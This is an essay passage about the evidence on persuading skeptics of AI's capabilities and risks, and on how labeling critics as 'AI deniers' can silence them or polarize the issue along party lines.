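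Campaigners who hope to alarm people by telling them that powerful AI is close may have little success. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, gave Americans a text, chosen at random, in which experts predicted that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those who read the earliest date weren't significantly more alarmed than those who read the latest.

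A long discussion might do more than a short text, but the evidence is weak. At the March 2026 Harvard event, the audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people answered a survey before and after the event, and that their median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%. They had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the survey can't show how the event would affect a skeptic.

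Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They wanted to know which messages would get people to act. A message can do that without making anyone's beliefs more accurate, so the study is better evidence about campaigning than about correcting mistakes.

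Letting skeptics try the tools seems a more promising way to change their minds about what AI can do, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the only thing that had ever worked on skeptical friends was giving them a coding agent to use. The commenter also worried that people who become convinced that AI is powerful often want to build it, so persuading someone that AI is capable may not make them more careful. A researcher could test both points by giving a random half of a group of skeptics a good agent for a month, then asking the whole group what they think AI can do and how dangerous they think it is.

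### What the label costs

A stigmatizing label can stop people from saying what they think without changing their minds, and some of those people will be right. If colleagues treat every complaint about AI as denial, a nurse who sees a hospital's new AI system miss sick patients may keep quiet, and fewer of the system's mistakes will come to light. The people who are most certain that AI is useless are less likely to keep quiet, because they may take the insult as a sign of their independence.

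Labels can also turn a factual question into a test of party loyalty, and even good evidence has less influence once people connect an opinion with their party. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans, in which party identity, and especially the politicization of science, could weaken the effect of a message about the scientific consensus.

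In early 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, wrote that AI had not become a strongly polarizing political issue. Six months later, Trump called warnings about AI a hoax. Baum had advised keeping AI nonpartisan in 2018, and praised two early American bills on AI that had sponsors from both parties. Rutger Bregman did the opposite when he described AI denial as "a problem of the left". His description gives people on the left a reason to hear evidence about AI as an attack on their side, and people on the right a reason to repeat that evidence as an attack.

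You can usually correct the mistake without calling anyone a denier. Someone who says that AI makes programmers slower may be relying on METR's trial of early-2025 tools. A reply that names the trial and its date and describes the newer studies gives them something to check. It also lets them answer that the newer studies measure how much code people write, which may not be the same as how much useful software they produce.
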